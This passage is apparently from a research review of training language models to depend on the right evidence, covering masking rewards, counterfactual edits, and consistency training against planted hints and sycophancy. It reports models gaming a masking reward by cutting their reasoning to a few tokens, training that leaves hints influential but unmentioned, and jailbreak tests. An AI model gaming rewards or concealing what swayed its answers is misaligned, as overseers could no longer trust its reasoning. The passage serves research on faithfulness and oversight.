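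GPT-5.5 classified 41.9% of CIPO's attempts as resting mainly on retrieved text, compared with 29.9% of IGPO's. Among attempts with the right answer, the shares were 70.2% for CIPO and 59.4% for IGPO, so about 30% of CIPO's right answers still came mainly from memory.

### Rewarding sensitivity to the wrong text

Search results usually mix useful and useless passages, and an agent can earn a masking reward by reacting to either. Guo and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by changing which text they masked when computing the reward. All four versions kept the reward for a correct final answer. The second and third columns give the share of attempts they judged to depend on text that supports the answer and on irrelevant text, respectively. Selectivity is higher when an agent depends more on supporting text, though the paper gives no formula for it.

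| Text masked for the reward | Depends on supporting text | Depends on irrelevant text | Selectivity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the retrieved text (CIPO) | 55.2% | 10.6% | 66.7 | 45.6 |
| Only the supporting text | 62.5% | 14.2% | 60.2 | 44.8 |
| A random stretch of the context | 35.0% | 34.5% | 2.1 | 38.2 |
| Only the non-supporting text | 28.4% | 45.3% | −20.5 | 34.5 |

The last agent learned to rely on unhelpful text, as the masking reward encouraged, and the reward for correct answers was not enough to offset the harm. Its average F1 of 34.5 was the lowest of the four. It was also about six points below GRPO with no masking reward, an estimate based on the 12% gain that the paper reports for CIPO over GRPO.

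The answer reward still matters when the program masks everything. Adding it to the masking reward cut the agent's reliance on irrelevant text from 31.7% to 10.6%. The masking reward made the agent respond to the search results, and the answer reward favored the responses that helped.

### Comparing one image region with others

*Evidence-RL* builds a control into the reward itself. For each training image, the program takes an object's outline from existing annotations as the likely evidence. It replaces the model's internal features for that region with the average of their surroundings, which removes what was there without drawing anything new. It then does the same to several other regions of similar size. If $s_{\text{ev}}$ is the drop in the answer's log-likelihood for the evidence region, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the others, the evidence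 margin is

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. The function tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. A model that reacts equally to any damaged region has a margin of about zero.

When the researchers treated a random object's box as the evidence region, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, so the reward depends on which region the program masks. The margin is still a rough guide, since the annotated region beat the others only 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the random box. It also works poorly for yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where only 21% of the groups of attempts had any differences in reward, compared with 99.5% for counting questions.

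The margin enters the full reward through

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is the score for the answer. Suppose it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 0.98 with a margin of 0.3 but only 0.02 with a margin of −0.3, which is less than the 0.03 that a wrong answer earns with a margin of 0.3. The paper describes correctness as the dominant part of the reward, but that fails if the program picks the wrong region and a well-founded answer gets a negative margin.

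Four models' average scores over nine tests rose by 1.3 to 11.3 points. The paper compares the evidence reward with the answer reward alone only for Qwen3.5-9B, which gained the most. That model averaged 62.5 before training, 61.2 after answer-only training and 73.8 after training with the evidence reward. The comparison probably overstates the evidence reward's benefit. Answer-only training cut the score on MMMU, a set of college exam questions, from 66.2 to 36.0, and a stronger prior seems unlikely to explain so large a drop. On another test, the paper lists the same untrained score, 46.44, for Qwen3.5-9B and an older model. Qwen3.5-9B scored about 73 on that test after either kind of training, so its untrained score may be a copying error.

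The evidence reward can also suppress knowledge that a model should use. One science question, shown with a blank image, asks whether a cement truck's mass is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model chose 20 tons, while the trained one said it couldn't tell from the image. The researchers consider this the intended behavior, but general knowledge is enough to answer the question, with or without an image. On eight tests without images, however, average accuracy fell by only 0.27 points.

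A model can also exploit such a reward by leaving out words that don't depend on the image. In a variant that scored every word of the reasoning, the model raised its average margin this way until its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens. CIPO's score is also an average over tokens, so search agents may be able to use a similar shortcut.

### Removing evidence and replacing it

Masking removes evidence, while an edit replaces it. To see why the difference matters, suppose the second search in the film example returns a page saying that Anna Berg was born in Oslo, and three models each answer "Oslo" with probability 0.9.

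| How the model uses the page | "Oslo" with the page masked | Masking score | Answer if the page is edited to say "Bergen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the birthplace | 0.3 | 1.10 | Bergen |
| Is reminded of a memorized fact | 0.3 | 1.10 | Oslo |
| Ignores it | 0.9 | 0 | Oslo |

Masking is enough to tell the third model from the other two, but telling the first from the second requires the edit. The second model behaves like the vision-language models that recognized a rabbit and then gave the usual number of ears.

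Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, trained a model with masking and then tested it with edits. Their agent answers questions about a room from a given position in it. It first requests evidence from one of four tools, which return a list of likely objects, their coordinates, their direction and distance from the viewer, or a cropped picture. The reward for a request is based on

$$\text{EG} = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\ln \pi(y^* \mid x, a, e) - \ln \pi(y^* \mid x, a, \varnothing)\Big]$$

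where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the question, $a$ is the request, $e$ is the evidence returned and $\varnothing$ is a fixed placeholder. Suppose the question is what stands at the viewer's two o'clock, and the answer is a lamp. If the list of directions raises the probability of "lamp" from 0.2 to 0.8, its gain is 1.39. If a cropped picture raises it only to 0.25, the gain is 0.22.

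Unlike CIPO, which scores whatever the agent did next, this reward scores the correct answer, so misleading evidence gets a negative score. The reward mainly teaches the agent which evidence to request, because its formula doesn't include the agent's own answer.

Adding the reward to training that otherwise rewarded only answers and format raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MSQA, the set of questions it trained on, from 62.6% to 63.2%. On Beacon3D, a separate test, the share of objects about which the agent got every question right rose from 22.9% to 25.4%. A second addition, which makes the agent try its least-used tools during training, helped more on MSQA and less on Beacon3D. The full method combines the two.

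For the edit test, Hu and colleagues altered the evidence that the tools returned. Relevant edits changed the correct answer, and irrelevant ones did not.

| Model | Original evidence | Relevant edits | Irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| After the full method | 56.8% | 55.9% | 56.8% |

The trained model kept nearly all its accuracy when edits changed the answer, although in training it had only seen evidence removed. This suggests that sensitivity learned from masking carries over to edits. But the earlier model must also have followed most of the edits, since a model that ignored the evidence would have got almost all its previously right answers wrong. The table also doesn't include a model trained with GRPO on answers and format alone, which might have improved as much.

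Hu and colleagues got lower accuracy on MSQA when they swapped the placeholder for other content during training. Random tokens gave 62.2%, compared with 65.7% for the full method. The output of a different tool gave 21.2%, far below the 58.1% from before reinforcement learning. Neither replacement was a minimal edit with a known new answer. A different tool may describe the same object, and then the correct answer stays likely and good evidence earns no reward.

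### Rewards for any changed answer

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed early attempt to reward changed answers, an obvious choice if a model should respond to edits. One model, the Proposer, writes hypothetical changes to a case, such as a different blood pressure in a patient's record. A second model, the Solver, reads them and reconsiders the original case. Only the Proposer is trained. The edits are there to make the Solver reflect, and they don't alter the real record, so the correct answer stays the same.

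A new answer can therefore be a correction or a harmful reversal, and the two have opposite effects on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

A reward for any change adds the two probabilities instead of subtracting one from the other. Han and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who survived. For one, a hypothetical rise in blood pressure led the Solver to lower its estimated chance of death from 64% to 15%, which corrected its prediction. For the other, a similar edit raised the estimate from 3% to 59%, which made a correct prediction wrong. The failed reward gave both edits equal credit, although the new error canceled the benefit of the correction.

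Later results on 138 diagnosis questions, from Proposers trained on written examples, show that a reward for changed answers can rank the worse of two systems higher. The Solver started with 48 right answers. With a Proposer trained on 400 examples, it corrected 36 errors, changed 7 right answers to wrong ones and switched between wrong answers 6 times, ending with 77 right answers. With a Proposer trained on 533 examples, it again corrected 36 errors but changed no right answers and switched between wrong answers only once, ending with 84 right answers. A reward for changed answers would still score the first Proposer higher, because it led to 49 changes and the second led to 37.

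The replacement reward is positive when the Solver corrects an error or keeps a right answer. It adds bonuses for plausible edits and for greater confidence in the correct answer only if the revised answer is right. In predicting deaths in hospital, further training with this reward raised accuracy from 73.7% to 84.2%. But the Solver barely improved at ranking patients by risk. The chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived stayed at about 75%. Most of the patients survived, so accuracy may have risen mainly because the Solver predicted death less often, closer to the actual rate.

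Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, edit the model's own reasoning instead of its evidence. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, is a fine-tuning loss and not reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning $T$ for a question $X$, and a small editing network changes a critical step to produce $T'$, for example by turning a plus into a minus. If a checking program accepts $T$ and rejects $T'$, training minimizes

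$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(y^* \mid T, X) - \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid T', X)\big)$$

where $Y$ is the final answer. The second term penalizes the model for giving much the same answer after the edit.

After ordinary fine-tuning, editing a step changed the answer on 22.4% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems that had been answered correctly. With reinforcement learning, this share rose to 85.1%, while accuracy fell slightly from 81.3% to 80.5%. The share was 64–76% for kinds of edit not included in training. On biomedical questions, the models kept their answer after 86.2% of paraphrases, up from 65.8%, so they had not simply become erratic.

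However, both the loss and the measure count any change in the answer. In the paper's example, an edit turns the step "20 − 8" into "20 + 8", and the trained model changes its answer from 12 to 28. A change to 500 would also have counted. The edit also leaves the question unchanged, so if the question says that someone had 20 apples and gave away 8, the correct answer is still 12, and a careful reader would notice the bad step and ignore it. The training makes the written reasoning determine the answer, which helps people audit that reasoning, but it does so by penalizing the model for recovering from an error. The question is the evidence here, and the method can teach a model to follow its own written reasoning even when the question contradicts it.

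### Six kinds of edit kept for testing

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used no edited evidence in training, which makes it a cleaner test of transfer. Its method, PCCC-RL, varies the agent's actions. It returns to a saved point in a search, runs both the action the agent chose and an alternative, and has the same frozen agent finish both attempts. The difference between their final scores is the credit for the chosen action. An attempt scores 1 only if the answer is right and the agent cites the complete set of supporting passages.

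The test used 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each of six edit types, with eight training runs per method. Ordinary training uses no replays. The matched method uses the same number of replays as PCCC-RL but calculates credit from them more simply. C3 is an earlier method that also runs alternative actions. The scores are percentages of correct responses to the edited evidence.

| Edit | Correct response | Ordinary training | Matched replays | C3 | PCCC-RL |
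|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the answer | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Irrelevant text added | Keep the answer | 91.0 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Evidence deleted | Report that it is missing | 63.5 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Relation changed | Change the answer | 58.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| Scope changed | Change the answer | 50.6 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Value changed | Change the answer | 61.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 | 71.0 |

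PCCC-RL beat ordinary training by 10 to 12 points on each of the four edits that should change the response. It also improved on the two that should not, so the agent had not just become more likely to change its answer. However, C3 achieved most of the same gains, and the methods rank in almost the same order on ordinary questions. Some of the improvement may come from a general skill at finding and combining passages, which would also help with edited evidence.

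Deletion resembles masking because it removes a fact without supplying another. In one pair, the edit deletes the sentence giving the birthplace of a museum's founder, and the agent should reply that the evidence is now insufficient to answer the question. All four methods did better on deletions than on any of the three types of edit that replaced a fact, so a test that only removed evidence would have overstated how responsive these agents are.

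Changes of scope remained the hardest edits for every method, although PCCC-RL's improvement over ordinary training was slightly larger there than on any other edit. When told that not all of six sensors had passed a test, the agent concluded that some had passed, but the sentence would also be true if none had. Meng and colleagues point out that the reward does not directly teach this kind of inference.

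## Prompts with and without a planted hint

A planted hint is an answer-preserving edit, like the paraphrases in Meng and colleagues' test, but harder to ignore because it points to a particular answer. For example, a researcher adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question without giving any reason to believe it. A model that switches to B has responded to something that isn't evidence. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

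### Training a model to ignore the hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a remedy that needs no correct answers. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model $\pi_0$ first answers the plain question $x$. A program then adds a hint toward a randomly chosen option, which gives the prompt $x_h$, and training makes the model repeat its earlier response $y$:

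$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x_h), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

The hint is random and the model wrote $y$ without seeing it, so a model can ignore the hint and predict $y$ just as well.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on 10,000 of these prompts mixed with ordinary instructions. The only hint in training was a user's suggested answer, worded 64 ways. They trained a control model on its own responses to questions without a hint. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint pointed to it. For the tests using "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

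| Hint | Untrained | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square that marked the right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples in which good bets always paid off | 34 | 33 | 25 |
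| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained hint by 86% and the effect of the eight other hints by 37% on average. The control reduced the effect of those eight by 12%, so about a third of BCT's reduction on them could come from further training of any kind. Variety mattered here too, since training with one wording of the suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases reduced the effect of the other hints by only 20% on average.

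Transfer was weakest for arguments and answer order. Changing the order adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. An argument looks more like evidence than a bare suggestion does, and Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copied the argument's faulty steps.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to newer models and compared it with activation consistency training (ACT). ACT trains the model's internal activity on the hinted prompt to match its original activity on the plain one, at the tokens after the hint. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 27B avoided it 70.4% of the time before training, 80.0% after BCT and 82.4% after ACT. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figures were 86.0%, 89.2% and 86.7%. Accuracy on plain questions changed by less than three points in each case. The test used new questions with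 the same type of hint as in training, so these results don't measure transfer to other types of hint.

The same team used BCT against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a role-play. On one test, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered only 73.1% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1%. Part of that loss came from how the team chose its training settings. Irpan and colleagues also warn that consistency training could teach a model to ignore too much, in ways their tests would not detect.

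### Hints that still work but go unmentioned

BCT trains the model to copy a whole response to a plain question, including the reasoning. That response never mentions a hint, so the model also learns not to mention one. In Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, models trained with BCT mentioned hints less often even when the hint had changed their answer. This would make the hint's influence harder to detect from the reasoning.

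Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the final answers. Let $p_h$ be the share of attempts that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. Attempt $i$ on the hinted prompt earns

$$r_i = -(p_h - p_0)(T_i - p_h)$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the attempt gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model chooses B in 40% of attempts with the hint and 5% without it. An attempt that answers B earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other attempt earns 0.14. Once the two rates match, every reward is zero. The model remains free to discuss the hint in its reasoning.

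Imran and colleagues trained two models on wrong arguments and tested them on five other kinds of hint. For Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and BCT reduced the influence of those hints by about the same amount. For GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced their average influence. BCT made that model more likely to stick with a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply. Rate matching mostly preserved mentions of the hint, although GPT OSS 20B mentioned the kind of hint used in training less often.

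### When the hint is right

All these tests used hints toward wrong answers, but Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also used hints toward right ones in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same suggested answers with four methods: BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns.

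On questions that a model got wrong without help, the untrained models followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both kinds by about the same amount. Across the methods, the drop for right suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

The training data should produce this result. The suggestion was right for 239 of the 1,213 training questions, or 20%, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. Right and wrong suggestions also read the same, so to follow only the right ones, a model would need to already partly recognize the correct answer or know something about the person making the suggestion.

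How much a suggestion should count depends on its source, as with retrieved passages. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 20% on a four-option question, and a user whose mistakes are spread evenly suggests B. If the user is right 25% of the time, the suggestion carries no information and B should stay at 20%. If the user is right 80% of the time, they are 12 times as likely to suggest B when it is correct as when another given option is correct, so B should rise to 75%. Consistency training teaches the model to ignore the suggestion in both cases.

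The methods also transferred poorly to hints in new positions in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. Among hints that were about equally strong before training, ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when the hint came before the answer options and by 17% when it came after. Rate matching on Llama depended least on hint position. Resetting a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer corrected 60–91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, so training had weakened the hint's effect without removing the mechanism behind it.

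### Resisting pressure and responding to evidence

A model can also resist hints by never changing its answer. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) introduces a test that detects this. Each problem has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and gives clues of stated strength, so the correct probability of each answer is known. A user then disagrees with the model, which is evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable but only pressure if the user is merely insistent.

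Before training, Qwen2.5-7B made little use of the user's stated reliability. It changed its answer 60% of the time when a user described as an expert disagreed, and 54% of the time when the user was described as no more accurate than chance. The 3-billion-parameter version changed its answer 92% of the time in both cases.

The next table shows how often the 7B model kept its answer under pressure and how often it changed correctly in response to evidence.

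| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28% | 88% |
| Pushing internal activity in one fixed direction | 53% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning only to resist | 100% | 1% |
| Copying activity from a pressure-free run | 100% | 100% |
| A trained, single-run version of the copying method | 73% | 97% |

The fine-tuned model learned to keep its answer whatever the user said. It therefore resisted three families of pressure phrasing that were absent from its training, which would look like excellent transfer on a test of sycophancy alone. Fine-tuning met both aims only when the training data contained explicit examples of both. Yang and Yeung saw signs that this version had memorized the templates, and they don't report its scores in their main table.

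The copying method uses a counterfactual edit while the model is answering instead of in training. It runs the model on the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence kept, then copies the internal activity of a few late layers into the run on the full prompt. Someone has to know which words are pressure and which are evidence, which is the hard part in an ordinary conversation. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the perfect scores therefore show what is possible with that knowledge.

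Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same conflict on existing datasets. They applied pressure by having a user propose a wrong answer after the model had given the right one, and provided evidence by showing a reference note after the model had answered wrongly. They used DPO to train four models to resist pressure, to use the notes, or both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where lower is better for yielding and higher is better for updating.

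| Dataset | Yielding: trained to resist | Trained on both | Updating: trained to resist | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | −20.8 | +0.1 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | −46.9 | +9.6 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −26.4 | −53.7 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | +11.1 | −18.3 | +7.3 |

Training only to resist didn't always make the model worse at updating, and on PopQA it improved both measures. Where it did harm, the size of the harm could depend heavily on the source of the evidence. On AQuA, updating fell by 18.3 points when the worked solution came as a reference note, and by 53.2 when the user presented the same solution as their own view. The model had apparently learned to discount what users say, even when they give good reasons.

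Training on both aims helped, but less reliably than Yang and Yeung's result might suggest. It failed to improve both behaviors together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to pressure even before this training.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that less sycophantic models also tend to update less when they should. A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses prompts in which the model's own answer, the user's suggested answer and the answer in the supplied text are all different, so the response shows which one the model followed.

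A model that passes both kinds of test may have learned only that pressure and evidence are worded differently. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) therefore adds a third test, in which the evidence is worded the same way but comes from a source the prompt describes as unreliable. A model that weighs reliability should reject this evidence.

### Explaining whether a hint mattered

Pairs of prompts with and without a hint can also train a model to report what influenced it, which is a different skill from depending on the right input. A model that followed every hint and always reported doing so would describe its influences accurately but still answer incorrectly when the hint was wrong.

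Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would let a second language model, called the simulator, predict their answer to an edited question. The simulator receives the hinted question and the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what that model would answer without the hint. Training favors reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence.

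In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was a big deal and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model argued for "no" without mentioning her opinion. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered "no". The explanation was now honest, but the answer still followed the hint. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method does not specify what a model should rely on.

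The score for hints is the geometric mean of the share of influenced cases that the simulator caught and the share of uninfluenced cases in which it raised no false alarm. A simulator that caught a quarter of the influenced cases with no false alarms would score 50%. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b on general knowledge questions and also helped on hints absent from training. It helped much less with hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. In a test with Qwen3-235B, the score for those hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for hints in favor of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

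For edits that changed the question itself, such as replacing "most" with "least", the gain was about 2 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the second is in plain accuracy, and the simulator was already right about three quarters of the time, which left less room to improve. But on two of the four main datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning, and on general knowledge questions there was no gain. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two kinds of edit and saw no transfer between them.

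### Predicting the effect of edits to real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a much wider range of edits. Its system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It samples a model's responses to each prompt, and a second model picks out an unexpected behavior. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

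In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the model had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Each experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behavior. The answer is "yes" if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved the rate by at most 15. CHIVE discards experiments in between. The "no" questions are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. To save money, each rate in the training data was estimated from 10 responses instead of 30, so a "no" label there means a difference of at most one response in ten. One training run of 28,330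 investigations cost about $26,000.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 questions about its own behavior and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. One test used Reddit posts in which the user gave an opinion about who was at fault, and the other used exam questions with hints from Hase and Potts. Each model saw its own response to the hinted prompt and predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same predictions as an outside observer. The hint had mattered in half of the cases in each test, so accuracy can be calculated from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers.

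| Predictor | Reddit: "yes" when the hint mattered | "Yes" when it didn't | Accuracy | Exam: "yes" when the hint mattered | "Yes" when it didn't | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 86.5% | 83% | 53% | 65% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 77.5% | 75% | 10% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 50% | 19% | 1% | 59% |
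| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 55.5% | 45% | 1% | 72% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 64.5% | 62% | 3% | 79.5% |

Training on varied edits transferred unevenly to planted hints. The small model became good at the Reddit test, but on the exam questions it still answered "yes", meaning the hint had mattered, in more than half of the cases where it hadn't. The large model rarely answered "yes" even after training. It ranked the cases better than its accuracy suggests, so a lower threshold for "yes" would have helped. One weakness of the exam results is that answers that didn't depend on the hint were more likely to be correct, so a predictor could score better by answering "yes" whenever an answer looked wrong.

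Karvonen and colleagues report AUROC on new investigations, which is the chance that a predictor gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Both trained models improved substantially over their untrained versions and came within 0.03 of Opus. This held for new conversations from the same source and for prompts from PETRI, a tool that generates scenarios to provoke bad behavior. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

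A further experiment shows that a model can learn one of the two skills without the other. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary responses almost unchanged, and it predicted no better than the main version. They suggest using such a penalty to add self-prediction to a finished model without changing its behavior. A model trained this way would still misread `randomNum`, even if it could predict that new names would fix the error.

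It is also unclear whether such predictions draw on anything an outsider couldn't learn. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found a different result with Qwen3.6-27B, after adding a separate observer role that shares the model's weights and answers questions about the model's behavior. The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907 at detecting sycophancy, lies and other misbehavior in tests unlike its training, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

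CHIVE-style edits were only partly responsible for that result. A second stage of training used them, along with multiple-choice questions, to teach the observer to reason before answering. This stage raised its AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still below the 0.907 it reached without reasoning. Throughout training, a separate objective kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original, so the observer learned to detect sycophancy in a model that had not been trained to be less sycophantic.
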